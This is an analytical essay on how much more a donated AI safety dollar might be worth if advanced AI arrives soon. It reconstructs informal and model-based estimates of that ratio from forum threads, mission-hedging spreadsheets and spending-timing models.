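# How much more an AI safety dollar is worth if advanced AI comes soon: the informal estimates

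## What it means for a dollar to be worth more in fast-AI worlds

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. It includes technical research, policy work and training people for both, and private donors fund much of it. A donor who plans to support the field over the next few decades has to decide how much to give now and how to invest the rest, for example in a broad index fund or in shares of the companies that build AI.

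Both choices depend on when advanced AI arrives. If AI systems take over all AI research and development by 2029, money that a donor has set aside for 2040 probably comes too late to affect how that goes. If this happens in 2045 instead, money kept back has had almost twenty years to grow, and a donor who gave everything in 2026 has nothing left to give in the years just before. Since nobody knows which it will be, the donor needs to estimate how much good a dollar would do in each case. Analysts and funders have made rough estimates, which range from a dollar doing a hundred times more good if AI comes early to it doing modestly less, and most of them present their estimates as guesses.

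A timeline is the time until AI reaches some stated level, usually the full automation of AI research and development. A fast world is a possible future in which AI reaches that level soon, and a slow world is one in which it does so late. The marginal value of a safety dollar is the good that one more dollar does, given what donors already spend. The value ratio, R, is that marginal value in a fast world divided by its value in a slow world. If one more dollar does ten times as much good in the fast world, R is 10. If it does 30% less good there, R is 0.7.

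### Probability and impact leverage

R does not depend on how likely each world is, so someone can think fast AI is unlikely and still believe that a dollar would do far more good if it came.

To choose between grants, a donor has to multiply the good a dollar does in each world by that world's probability. Suppose the fast world has a 25% chance and the slow world 75%, and the donor is choosing between two equally expensive projects, one that helps only in the fast world and one that helps only in the slow world. Count a dollar's good as 1 in the slow world and R in the fast world. If R is 2, the fast-world project scores 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and the slow-world project scores 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so the slow-world project is the better choice even though a dollar does twice as much good in the fast world. If R is 10, the fast-world project scores higher, at 2.5 to 0.75. The projects tie at R = 3 because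 the odds against the fast world are 3 to 1.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a note from the research organisation Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, separates how likely a timeline is from how much impact a person can have if it comes true. It calls the second factor "leverage". This is impact leverage, meaning how much a unit of money or work changes the outcome in a given world, and is unrelated to the financial sense of investing borrowed money.

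Impact leverage also depends on how good the future would be if people avoided a takeover by AI systems. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the forum version of the Forethought note, describes this consideration as neglected. Two donors could agree that a dollar cuts the risk by the same amount in both worlds and still disagree about R, because one of them expects people in the fast world to make poor use of the future even if they avoid a takeover.

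Some writers publish only the product of probability and leverage. The post *Timelines to what?* reweights a set of timeline probabilities by leverage and gets 24% of the weight on 2029–2032, 19% on 2033–2036 and 13% on the years after 2036, which leaves about 44% for the years before 2029. The post uses these weights to decide against spending two years on a master's degree, and they work well for that purpose. But R can't be calculated from the weights alone. An even split of weight between fast and slow worlds could come from a 50% chance of fast AI with R at 1, or from a 10% chance with R at 9.

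### How much money to have in each world

Investments differ from grants because the price of a bet depends on how likely it is to pay off. The derivation below is idealised, but most published ratios rely on something like it.

Take a donor with 1 million dollars who gives the fast world a probability p. Suppose somebody sells bets on AI timelines at fair odds, meaning that each bet costs exactly what it pays on average. A contract that pays one dollar in the fast world, and nothing otherwise, costs p dollars, and the matching contract for the slow world costs 1 − p. Leave interest aside for now. The donor can then arrange to have any sum F in the fast world and any sum S in the slow world, as long as

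p × F + (1 − p) × S = 1 million.

If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of spending does the same amount of good. The good done is then a × log F in the fast world and b × log S in the slow one, where the constants a and b measure how much money matters in each. One more dollar is worth a/F in the fast world and b/S in the slow one. When the two worlds have equal money, the ratio of these values is a/b, which is R.

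To find the best plan, look at what one more dollar of today's money buys. Put into the fast-world contract, it buys 1/p dollars there, and the donor collects them with probability p. The p's cancel, and the expected gain is a/F. Put into the slow-world contract, by the same reasoning, it gains b/S. If one of these were larger, the donor could do better by shifting money towards it, so at the best plan they are equal:

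a/F = b/S, and therefore F/S = a/b = R.

The donor should have R times as much money in the fast world as in the slow one. This ratio doesn't depend on how likely the fast world is, because the price of a bet on a world is proportional to that world's probability. The probability does affect how much of today's money the donor has to stake. With a 25% chance of the fast world, 1 million dollars divides up as follows.

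| R | Money in the fast world | Money in the slow world | Share of today's money staked on the fast world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.08 million | 0.31 million | 77% |
| 1 | 1 million | 1 million | 25% |
| 0.7 | 0.76 million | 1.08 million | 19% |

The middle row is an old gambling rule, the Kelly rule. A physics paper, *Kelly Betting with Quantum Payoff* (2020), restates it for a horse race. To make wealth grow fastest over many races, the gambler bets all of it on each race, dividing it among the horses in proportion to their chances of winning. If the odds also match those chances, the gambler ends up with the same sum whichever horse wins.

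Economists know the condition a/F = b/S from insurance theory. *State-Dependent Utility and Insurance Purchase Decisions* gives the standard result that people who choose well equalise the marginal value of their spending across possible states of the world. Under some simplifying assumptions, full insurance is best if money matters equally in every state, which corresponds to R = 1. The row for R = 0.7 has a counterpart in *Long Term Care Insurance with State-Dependent Preferences*, which models people for whom ordinary spending is worth less once they depend on others for care. Even at fair prices, nobody in the model wants complete insurance against that state, and some want none.

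In the horse-race paper, odds are fair when the track takes no cut, though the track may still misjudge the horses. Suppose the market puts the fast world at 10% while the donor believes 25%. The same algebra then gives F/S = 3R, so a donor who thinks money matters equally in both worlds would still want three times as much in the fast one, because they disagree with the market's forecast. Buying AI shares is therefore weak evidence of a high R unless we also know what the buyer thinks of the market's timelines.

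### Mission hedging and mission leveraging

The idea that a charity should invest so that it has more money when money does more good predates the discussion of AI timelines. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, a 2017 Federal Reserve staff working paper, Roth Tran coined the term "mission hedging" for a foundation buying extra shares in the companies it opposes. Her example is a foundation that fights lung cancer and holds more tobacco stock than an ordinary investor would, so that it has more money if smoking rises and there is more for it to do.

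In her model, shifting money from one asset to another changes the foundation's expected success by the sum of two terms. The first is the difference in the assets' expected returns times the average marginal value of a dollar to the foundation. The second is the covariance between that marginal value and the difference in returns, which is positive when the new asset tends to return more in cases where a dollar matters more. If marginal value never varies, the covariance is zero and the foundation should invest like anyone else.

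The case for hedging depends on a dollar doing more good when the problem is worse. Roth Tran assumes that it does, and describes when the assumption is reasonable. An advertising campaign that persuades a fixed fraction of smokers to quit does more good per dollar when there are more smokers. For a programme that helps a fixed number of people, hedging is worthwhile only if each additional smoker does more harm than the last. For AI safety, the corresponding assumption is that R is above 1, and the model does not establish whether that is true.

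Mission hedging means investing so as to have more money in worlds where the problem is worse, in the belief that a dollar does more there. Mission leveraging means investing so as to have more money in worlds where the problem is going better, for the same reason. If R is 10, a donor who thinks fast AI is more dangerous should hold extra AI shares, which is hedging. If R is 0.7, perhaps because a fast world leaves no time to turn money into useful work, the same donor should hold fewer AI shares than an ordinary investor, which is leveraging. R determines which way to tilt the portfolio, but whether the tilt counts as hedging also depends on which world is worse. Hedging narrows the gap between good and bad outcomes and leveraging widens it, though both raise the expected amount of good.

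Real AI shares are a rough substitute for the contracts in the derivation. *When to diversify?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, considers how much of a portfolio to put into them. The good a donor will do equals the future value of the portfolio times the impact per dollar at that time, so the expected good includes a covariance term, which acts like an extra investment return. For a donor who expects giving to become more cost-effective if AI progresses rapidly, the post assumes a correlation of only 30% between AI shares and impact per dollar, and finds it plausible that such a donor would put 20% of the portfolio into the shares. The post warns readers not to take the numbers literally, but 20% is far below the 77% that fair-odds contracts would call for at R = 10, and much of the gap arises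 because the shares are a poorer bet than the contracts.

### Why two ratios may not be comparable

Two published ratios can differ even when their authors agree about AI.

The estimates may be measuring different resources. The value of a person's own research, policy or advocacy, which the AI safety literature calls direct work, does not necessarily change with timelines in the same way as the value of money. According to the Forethought note, the effect of timelines depends on which problem one works on and which resource one is allocating. In its long scenario, full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2045, the safety community has had twenty more years to learn and accumulate resources, but may lack good ways to spend the money if the field is more crowded or leading AI development has moved to China. An experienced researcher could still be very useful then, while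 one more dollar might do little. *Timelines to what?* advises against the master's degree, but that advice is also about a person's working years, so a funder can't derive a spending schedule from it. The choice of problem can even determine whether work is more valuable in short or long timelines. In a comment on *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning for a wide range of arrival dates, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt takes seriously the argument that work on making the future better, as distinct from merely surviving, has more leverage in longer timelines, though he doesn't currently agree with it and is very uncertain.

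Estimates also differ in how much money the author assumes donors have in each world. The derivation above defined R at equal budgets, but real budgets won't be equal, since donors whose wealth is in technology shares will probably be richer if AI arrives soon. Suppose R is 10 at equal budgets and safety donors as a group will have five times as much to spend in the fast world. With logarithmic returns, the ratio at real budgets is 10 divided by 5, or 2, so one author could report 10 and another 2 without disagreeing. If all donors together followed the best plan, the ratio at real budgets would fall to 1.

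The rule F/S = R describes the whole pool of safety money, or a funder large enough to move it. A small donor's gifts hardly change the marginal value of a dollar, so if the ratio is 2 at real budgets, the algebra implies that the donor should stake everything on the fast world. *When to diversify?* acknowledges the case for small donors being far more willing to take risks, but argues that practical limits and doubts about the models outweigh it. It also advises donors to avoid assets that other donors already hold in large amounts.

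The ratio also depends on whether a donor holds the dollar today or spends it just before the critical period, because a dollar held today can grow, and it has longer to grow in a slow world. Suppose R is 3 for dollars at the moment of spending, and the fast world arrives in 3 years and the slow one in 20. At 5% a year, today's dollar becomes 1.16 dollars in the fast world and 2.65 in the slow one, so the ratio for today's dollar is 3 × 1.16 / 2.65, or about 1.3. At 7% a year it drops just below 1. The same correction applies to the fair-odds plan once interest is included. At 5%, the donor should aim for 1.3 times as much money in the fast world as in the slow one, instead of the 3 times that the simple rule gave.

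Estimates may also differ in which years they count as "short" and "long". Forethought's long scenario runs to 2045, while the last band in *Timelines to what?* starts right after 2036. The choice can change the result a lot if leverage doesn't rise or fall steadily with time. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2035 or 2045, and that a dollar does 2, 5 and 1 units of good in those cases. An analyst who draws the line between fast and slow at 2032 compares 2 with the average of 5 and 1, and gets an R of about 0.7. One who draws it at 2037 compares the average of 2 and 5 with 1, and gets 3.5.

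## The tenfold and hundredfold figures assumed in investment models

Ratios of 10 and 100 appear in a July 2021 comment thread under Hauke Hillebrandt's forum post *A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'* (2018). Hillebrandt extended Roth Tran's idea from foundations to anyone who wants to prevent some harm, and added a toy spreadsheet about climate change.

In the spreadsheet, a foundation with 1 million dollars faces two equally likely futures, one with 1 degree of warming and one with 4. A diversified portfolio earns 50,000 dollars in either. Fossil-fuel shares earn less on average, with 10,000 dollars in the mild future and 60,000 in the severe one. Hillebrandt then assumed that 1,000 dollars buys 10 years of healthy life in the mild future and 100 in the severe one. The fossil-fuel investor can therefore expect to buy 3,050 healthy years, and the diversified investor 2,750. With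 these returns, the fossil-fuel shares come out ahead only if a dollar buys more than 4 times as much healthy life in the severe future as in the mild one, and Hillebrandt assumed 10 times as much.

### Vollmer's spreadsheet

On 9 July 2021 Jonas Vollmer adapted the spreadsheet to AI. He assumed that AI companies return 20% a year over the next ten years if timelines are short, and less than the global market if they are long. He kept their overall expected return no higher than the market's, since otherwise the exercise would be "just making a bet on AI". He also assumed that money is 10 times more useful if timelines are short, and that utility is logarithmic. On these assumptions, holding the AI portfolio is as good as earning an extra 2% a year.

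Vollmer gives no reason for the 10. It matches the ratio in the climate example, so he may have kept it from there. He also doesn't say what AI has to be able to do for a timeline to count as short, but a ten-year run of high returns from mid-2021 suggests a date around 2031.

He said he had done this quickly, without thinking very carefully about the parameters or testing how sensitive the result was to them. He also guessed that 2% is less than the extra return an investor could expect from believing the market underrates short timelines. He thought the spreadsheet made an existing case for AI shares somewhat more robust.

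### Dickens's reply and the hundredfold variant

Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for donors, objected in a reply on 26 July that a portfolio of AI companies is poorly diversified, so its value swings more, which reduces compound growth. A share that rises 30% and then falls 30% ends up at 91% of its starting price, although its average return is zero. Investors call this effect volatility drag. In the standard model of share prices, the compound return equals the average return minus half the square of the volatility.

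Dickens assumed that the market has a compound return of 5% and a volatility of 15%, and that the AI portfolio has the same average return but a volatility of 30%. The market's average return is then 5% + 1.1% = 6.1%, and the AI portfolio's compound return is 6.1% − 4.5% = 1.6%. Keeping the 20% for the short-timelines world leaves 1.3% for the long-timelines world. Entering that figure in Vollmer's spreadsheet turns the gain of 2% a year into a loss of 1.1%. Dickens was about 60% confident that he had set up the calculation correctly.

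In the same comment, he noted that one could also adjust the model to favour hedging. He wrote that it was plausible that money is 100 times more valuable in the short-timelines world, in which case the AI portfolio is equivalent to a 24% higher return, even with his lower figure for its performance.

| Assumed ratio | AI shares' yearly return in the slow world | Reported gain over the market |
|---|---|---|
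| 10 | 4.7% | +2% a year |
| 10 | 1.3% | −1.1% a year |
| 100 | 1.3% | +24% a year |

On 29 July Dickens said his change cut the AI portfolio's overall expected return from 4.7% to 1.3%, but in his first comment the overall return is 1.6% and 1.3% is the return in the slow world. The table follows the first comment because its arithmetic works out.

Dickens calls the hundredfold figure plausible but gives no other support for it. He picked it to show the effect of a different input, so citing it as his estimate of R would be a mistake.

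The older comments under the post are sceptical that a dollar gains much value as a problem gets worse. In February 2018 a commenter, kbog, was inclined to think that it does gain value, but very little. Another replied that when an industry grows, the problem gets bigger but may also become harder to solve or less neglected, which could more than cancel the gain. Hillebrandt's post allows for a dollar's value to rise at first and then fall once it is too late to do much. Neither the post nor these comments give a value of R for AI.

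### The probability hidden in the results

The +24% can't quite be the extra annual return that AI shares are worth. If the market returns 5% a year in both the fast and slow worlds, a portfolio that beat it by 24 points in each would earn 29%. AI shares earn 20% in the fast world and less than the market in the slow one, so that portfolio would beat them in both, whatever the ratio. With a 5% market return, AI shares can be worth at most an extra 15 points a year.

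The three published results can be roughly reproduced, which helps to explain this. What follows is a reconstruction, and the real spreadsheet may work differently. Write p for the probability of the fast world, which neither commenter states, and s for the AI shares' slow-world return. With logarithmic utility, the AI portfolio's yearly advantage over the market is

p × R × (log 1.20 − log 1.05) + (1 − p) × (log(1 + s) − log 1.05).

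If p is 1.85%, this gives +2.2%, −1.0% and +23.6% for the three rows of the table, all within half a point of the reported figures. The same p fits the assumed returns, since a 20% return in 1.85% of cases and 4.7% in the rest average 5%, the market's return.

So the spreadsheet probably used a probability of about 2% for fast AI. It also seems to have reported the weighted sum without dividing it by the total weight, p × R + 1 − p, which is necessary to get an equivalent yearly return. The division makes little difference when R is 10, but when R is 100 it cuts the gain from 24 points to about 8.

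By the same formula, an all-AI portfolio beats the market if R exceeds about 1.1 with Vollmer's slow-world return of 4.7%, or about 14 with Dickens's 1.3%. The assumed R of 10 lies between these thresholds, so changing the return assumption was enough to reverse the answer.

The low probability of the fast world matters just as much. Suppose that probability is 25% and AI shares still average 1.6% a year overall. The break-even ratio then falls from 14 to about 2, even though AI shares must lose about 4.5% a year in the slow world. A tenfold ratio would make the AI portfolio the better choice by a wide margin. The −1.1% is therefore a poor guide for an investor who thinks fast AI is fairly likely.

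### The solver

The comparisons above are between a portfolio made up entirely of AI shares and one that holds the market. Vollmer pointed out on 27 July that, if Dickens's version was right, the best exposure to AI shares was presumably still a little above zero, though perhaps clearly below 100%. A small holding reduces diversification only slightly and still provides some extra money if advanced AI comes soon.

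He also defended his simpler treatment of risk. An investor who finds AI shares too volatile can hold fewer shares in total and keep the same return per unit of risk, so he expected a fuller model to give a similar result. Hillebrandt cited a finding that fifty randomly chosen stocks give 90% of the benefit of full diversification. Dickens answered that fifty stocks chosen because they all depend on AI are much less diversified than fifty random ones, which seems right.

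Hillebrandt had a different complaint. He thought returns on a diversified set of AI companies could be far higher than 20% if "transformative AI" arrived, and that this might be why Vollmer's 2% surprised him. He was using the definition from Open Philanthropy (the funder now called Coefficient Giving), which is AI that causes a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. At 20% a year, money grows about sixfold in ten years.

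On 30 July Dickens added a solver to the model, a program that searches for the mix with the highest expected utility. The resulting mix was 91.8% in the global market portfolio and 8.2% in the AI portfolio. The 8.2% is in addition to any AI companies already in the market portfolio. He called the parameters "fairly arbitrary" and said it was easy to get higher or lower allocations.

The exercise changed his mind somewhat. He had previously thought, on intuition alone, that investments with better characteristics crowded out mission hedging. On 31 July he gave a 70% chance that the best portfolio for an altruist contains some mission hedging, 50% that it contains at least 10%, and 20% that it consists entirely of mission hedging. He gave these credences "off the top of my head", and they are very spread out given that he had just computed 8.2%.

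He thought additional hedging was less likely to be worthwhile because effective altruists already hold a lot of technology shares. So he suggested that anyone hedging deliberately look for companies that stand to gain from AI but that other donors don't own, and said he would probably favour Nvidia over Google or Tesla.

### Replacing the ratio with a volatility

*When to diversify?*, the Total Portfolio Project's post on investing to give, has no fast world and no slow world, because impact per dollar varies continuously. The covariance term becomes

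mission-correlated return = correlation × volatility of impact per dollar × volatility of the investment.

A 20% volatility of impact per dollar means that the good a dollar does is typically about a fifth above or below what the donor expects. For an AI safety donor who holds AI shares, the post estimates a mission-correlated return of 1% a year, with a range of 0.4% to 3%, using the 30% correlation mentioned earlier. For a hypothetical space governance funder who holds SpaceX, the estimate is 8%, mostly because a single company matters much more to that cause.

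There are good reasons for a low correlation. In another comment from July 2021, Dickens wrote that higher output raises a company's share price only if prices don't fall enough to offset the extra sales, the revenue becomes profit, and the profit reaches the share price. He was writing about oil, but AI could also advance quickly while competition keeps AI companies' profits down.

Comparing this with a ratio of 10 requires converting a two-world ratio into a volatility. None of these authors publishes the conversion, but it is short. Suppose a dollar does 1 unit of good in the slow world and R units in the fast world, which has probability p. The average is 1 + p × (R − 1), and the standard deviation is (R − 1) × √(p × (1 − p)). The volatility of impact per dollar is the standard deviation divided by the average. At equal odds, this simplifies to (R − 1)/(R + 1).

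| R | Volatility at equal odds | Volatility if the fast world has a 25% chance | Mission-correlated return at equal odds, per year over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 166% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 82% | 120% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 58% | 1.4% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 19% | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 18% | 14% | −0.5% |

The last column uses the post's correlation of 30% and the 30% volatility that Dickens assumed for AI shares in 2021. It spreads the uncertainty over ten years by dividing the volatility by √10, as for a random walk. The sign changes for R = 0.7 because a dollar then does less good in worlds where AI shares do well. The formula is an approximation that works best over short periods and for small swings, so it is less reliable in the top rows.

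If the fast world has even odds, it hardly matters whether R is 10 or 100. A ratio of 10 already places about 91% of a dollar's expected good in the fast world, and a ratio of 100 raises that share to about 99%. Going from 1.5 to 3 makes a larger difference, raising the share from 60% to 75%. In the spreadsheet, going from 10 to 100 looked decisive partly because the fast world was so improbable.

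Reversing the same steps gives the ratio implied by the post's AI example. A mission-correlated return of 1%, divided by 0.3 × 0.3, implies that impact per dollar has a volatility of about 11% a year. If one year's volatility were the only uncertainty, R at equal odds would be 1.25. But AI timelines span many years, and Vollmer's figure of 10 applies after ten years. Over that period, 11% a year accumulates to about 35%, which corresponds to an R of roughly 2. The post's example is therefore much closer to indifference than Vollmer's spreadsheet, though both favour holding some AI shares.

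The figure of 2 is rough. The 0.4% at the bottom of the post's range would correspond to a ratio of about 1.3 over ten years, and the 3% at the top would require a volatility above 100%, which no ratio can produce at equal odds. Part of the post's range presumably comes from uncertainty about the correlation and the shares' own volatility, so it isn't a range for R alone.

The AI example draws on Dickens's own later research. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* uses industry revenue, benchmark scores and timeline forecasts to estimate the volatility of AI progress at between 4% and 20%. It puts the correlation for a simply constructed hedge at 0.3 at best. These are measurements of a sort, unlike the 10 and the 100, but they describe AI progress, and linking that progress to the good a dollar does requires a further assumption.

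In May 2026, Dickens took up a different question in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*: how much of his donor-advised fund (an account that holds money already committed to charity) he should give away each year. In his model, money stops mattering after the singularity, the point at which AI transforms everything, and he wants to give the same amount every year until then. He doesn't need a ratio to follow this rule, but it makes most sense if a dollar does about as much good in any year before the singularity, whenever the singularity comes. That would put R near 1 for dollars at the time they are spent.

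## What formal models imply about the ratio

In the mission-hedging spreadsheet, 10 and 100 were inputs. Other models start with an assumption about how money turns into safety, and a ratio follows from it. The modelers mostly wanted a portfolio or a yearly budget and didn't publish R, so nearly all the ratios below are calculated from published formulas and inputs, and the modelers haven't endorsed them.

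### Crowding

With logarithmic returns, the marginal value of a dollar is inversely proportional to S, the total spending on the problem. If the problem matters equally in both worlds, then

R = S in the slow world ÷ S in the fast world.

So R is how many times larger the field is in the slow world than in the fast one. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* compares artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) arriving in 2027 with AGI arriving in 2035 or 2045. The field has eight or eighteen more years to grow in the slower worlds, and compound growth over those years gives the ratio.

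| Yearly growth in safety spending | R with eight more years | R with eighteen more years |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| 15% | 3.1 | 12 |
| 25% | 6.0 | 56 |

The growth rate is a guess, and the eighteen-year column depends heavily on it. One set of figures comes from *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute. To set up their model, Cook and Corlouer guess that spending on AI safety research had grown by 25% a year since 2005, and spending on influencing AI developers and policy by 40% a year since 2015. They assume that Open Philanthropy's $243.5 million in AI grants was two-thirds of all spending.

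Those inputs imply that the field spent roughly $90 million in 2022. Eighteen more years of 25% growth would bring that to about $5 billion a year, more than the $4 billion the authors thought donors had committed to the problem in total. The 56 in the table would therefore require a lot of money from new donors.

Donors' wealth is another guide to growth, but not a steadier one. Cook and Corlouer estimate that money in the effective altruism community had grown 21% a year, to $32.3 billion in 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried held $17 billion of that, and his exchange, FTX, collapsed within three weeks of the post. Without his fortune, growth from the same starting figure is about 6% a year, the rate in the top row of the table.

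S is also ambiguous. It could mean spending in the year AI arrives or all spending up to then. If old research stays useful, the total is the better measure, and R then exceeds 1 even when the field isn't growing. For example, if a field has already spent five times its annual budget and keeps spending at the same pace for eight more years, its total rises to thirteen times that budget, so R is 13/5, or 2.6.

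Old research may not stay useful, though. Cook and Corlouer assume that the stock of research loses 3% of its value a year and the stock of influence 25%. The 3% looks optimistic, because they guess that only 1% to 30% of today's research on language models would still be useful if AGI came in 2050, a loss of 4% to 16% a year. Because of this decay, and before accounting for crowding, research bought now is worth about 1.3 times as much if AGI comes eight years sooner, and influence about 7 times as much.

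Their model allows a rough check of the logarithmic assumption. They ran it with different starting budgets and reported the resulting utility, which is the chance that AGI goes well, discounted for later dates. Utility is 0.219 with half the present budget, 0.317 with the present budget, 0.386 with one and a half times as much and 0.668 with ten times as much. Each doubling in that range adds between 0.10 and 0.12, which is close to logarithmic. The pattern fails far below the present budget, where going from a thousandth of it to a hundredth adds only 0.013. Because the inputs are guesses, this check shows that logarithmic returns are a fair summary of their model and perhaps not much more.

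Dickens thinks the logarithm overstates the value of large budgets, because it has no upper limit and the chance of a good outcome can't go above 100%. In *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* he makes marginal value proportional to 1/S^c, where c is 1 for logarithmic returns and larger if returns fall off faster. He sets c to 1.5 in his list of inputs and to 2 in his appendix. R is then the growth factor raised to the power c. With 10% annual growth over eight more years, R is 3.1 if c is 1.5 and 4.6 if c is 2, compared with 2.1 for logarithmic returns.

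Cook and Corlouer's equations have the opposite effect on the ratio. In their model, doubling a year's research spending produces 23% more research, so the marginal value of a dollar falls as 1/S^0.7, where S is that year's spending. The eight-year ratios become 1.7 if spending grows 10% a year and 3.5 if it grows 25%.

### Government, company and windfall money

S has to include the budget of any company safety team or government institute that does work a donor would otherwise have funded.

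The growth of money from other sources can change R a lot, even if donors behave the same way. In an invented example, donors supply a fifth of the money at the fast date and increase their spending by 10% a year for the next eight years. If the other four-fifths stays flat over that time, R is only 1.2. If it grows by 30% a year, R is 7.

R also depends on how companies set their safety budgets. If the budgets grow with time, the slow world has more company money when AI takes over research, and R rises. If companies instead set them by how capable their systems are, both worlds have about the same company money when AI reaches the stated level, and R goes back to about 1.2.

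Cook and Corlouer omit outside research from their model and expect this to be its biggest weakness, especially for people with long timelines. They reason that a little outside research can be ignored, and that with a great deal of it the donors' schedule hardly matters. If academics and companies would solve the problem anyway given twenty years, a donor's dollar does almost nothing in the slow world, and R could be very large. But outside money could also make some dollars more valuable, for example if companies pay for the technical work and too few people are working on policy.

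New private wealth is the other unknown. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* (2026) expects hundreds of billions of dollars of AI wealth to become available soon. It cites an essay by Nan Ransohoff, which estimates that the new capital could support 5,000 organisations like the Institute for Progress, a think tank, or 100 like the charity evaluator GiveWell. The money is for philanthropy in general, and nobody knows how much of it will go to AI safety. Ransohoff also expects it to arrive faster than anyone can absorb it. If that's right, it would crowd the field much more in the slow world than in the fast one, where most of it would still be unspent when AI took over research.

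### The success curve

Crowding does not account for how uncertain the outcome is. An extra dollar does little good if the world is almost certain to be either lost or safe.

A standard way to represent this is an S-shaped curve. Let x be total effort and p the chance of a good outcome, with

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(x − x₀)),

where x₀ is the effort that gives even odds. The slope of this curve is p × (1 − p), which is largest at p = 50% and shrinks towards zero at both ends. If a dollar buys the same amount of effort in either world, then

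R = p(1 − p) in the fast world ÷ p(1 − p) in the slow world.

If a slow world has an 85% chance of going well, its p(1 − p) is 0.1275. If a fast world has a 50% chance, its p(1 − p) is 0.25, so R is about 2. If the fast world's chance is only 10%, its p(1 − p) is 0.09, so R is about 0.7.

| Chance of a good outcome in the slow world | R, fast world at 10% | R, fast world at 25% | R, fast world at 50% |
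|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 3.9 | 5.3 |

A dollar is worth more in the fast world whenever that world's chance of a good outcome is closer to 50% than the slow world's. So two donors who agree that fast AI is more dangerous can disagree about whether R is above or below 1, because one thinks the fast world is dangerous and the other thinks it is nearly hopeless. Very high ratios require a slow world that is almost safe. The curve alone gives Vollmer's tenfold figure only if the slow world's chance of a good outcome is above 97%.

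*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook 2022), a follow-up to the joint post, assumes that the chance of AGI going well if it arrived that year is 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. Against a slow world at 85%, those give ratios of 1.5, 0.7 and 0.3. These inputs are a rough guide to the fast world, because they are for AGI arriving at once, and a world with five years to prepare should do somewhat better.

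The pessimist's 0.7 ignores crowding, which can push the ratio above 1. If effort grows with the logarithm of spending, a dollar buys less effort in a bigger field, and R is the success-curve ratio times the crowding ratio. With 10% annual growth in spending and eight more years, R is 0.7 × 2.1, or about 1.5. Less than four extra years of such growth would make the pessimist indifferent. Multiplying the two ratios doesn't double count, because the slow world's 85% reflects work already done there, while crowding affects the price of the next bit of work.

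Cook and Corlouer distinguish worlds where AGI will certainly go well, worlds where it certainly won't, and worlds where effort can make a difference, and they tell users to enter the chance of success for the last kind only. The same overall probability can therefore give different slopes. Suppose a donor gives the fast world a 10% chance of going well. That might mean a 10% chance whatever the details, for a slope of 0.09. Or the donor might be 80% sure the situation is hopeless and see even odds otherwise, for a slope of 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Similarly, a donor who gives the slow world 85% could be 70% sure that it's safe and see even odds in the remaining 30%, for a slope of 0.075. Depending on these breakdowns, R can be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.2 before crowding, so asking someone for their probability of doom in each world doesn't settle whether R is above or below 1.

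Dickens considered a version of this model and dropped it. In what he calls the binary function, AI safety needs some unknown amount of research. If people finish it before transformative AI arrives, the outcome is worth 1; otherwise it is worth 0. An extra dollar matters only if research would otherwise have fallen just short. He noticed that this might justify mission leveraging, since faster progress could put the required amount out of reach.

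He objected that the answer depends heavily on the choice of probability distributions, and that people tend to believe marginal research is worth more when there is less of it. The first objection is true, but it is a reason to be unsure about R, not to use a different function. The second is about what people believe, and they may be wrong. If the uncertainty about the required research follows a logistic distribution, the binary function is the success curve above, so anyone who finds the table plausible already accepts something like the binary function.

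### The linear function

For most of the essay, Dickens used a simpler assumption, which he had introduced in *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing*: the usefulness of money rises in direct proportion to the thing the donor worries about. For carbon dioxide, the reasoning is that the more of it there is in the air, the cheaper it is to extract. Under this assumption, a dollar spent on AI safety is worth twice as much if AI progress has gone twice as far. Roth Tran's example of an anti-smoking campaign that persuades a fixed fraction of smokers has the same proportional relationship.

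He admits that the analogy with carbon dioxide is poor, and supports the function with a different picture. Researchers draw ideas from an urn, and any idea might be the one that solves the problem. They start with the most promising ideas, so later draws are worth less. If AI arrives soon there are few draws, and the last one is still a good one. If AI takes a long time there are many, and an idea that a donor pays for now is one that somebody else would probably have drawn later anyway. Dickens concludes that the value of a draw is inversely proportional to the time left. (He actually writes that the probability of somebody else drawing the idea is inversely proportional to the time left, which must be a slip, as the argument needs that probability to rise.)

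If value is proportional to 1/T, where T is the time until transformative AI, R is the slow T divided by the fast T. Timelines of three and eleven years give an R of 3.7, while timelines of one and nine years give 9, though the gap is eight years in both cases. The urn model describes crowding too, with draws in place of dollars and a constant number of draws a year, so multiplying this ratio by the one in the crowding table would count the same effect twice. Dickens adds that with a finite urn, doubling the number of draws less than doubles the chance of drawing a particular idea. He thinks a more accurate urn model would make hedging look worse.

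To use the linear function in an investment model he needed to know how much AI progress varies, so he tried three proxies.

The first was the revenue of 66 industries between 1973 and 2013, weighted by their stock market value. The second was the Electronic Frontier Foundation's database of benchmark scores, which runs from 1984 to 2019 and holds only chess ratings until 2003. For the third, he took forecasts of when AGI would arrive from the prediction site Metaculus in April 2022 and treated one divided by the number of years remaining as a yearly rate of progress.

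The average volatility across his three categories is 13.7% a year, which accumulates to about 43% over ten years. A decade that is one standard deviation faster than expected therefore differs from one that is one standard deviation slower by 0.87 in logarithms, or a factor of about 2.4.

| Proxy for AI progress | Volatility per year | R, fast decade against slow decade |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus forecast, changes over time | 4.3% | 1.3 |
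| Metaculus, spread between forecasters | 8.9% | 1.8 |
| Average of the three categories | 13.7% | 2.4 |
| Benchmark scores | 15.4% | 2.6 |
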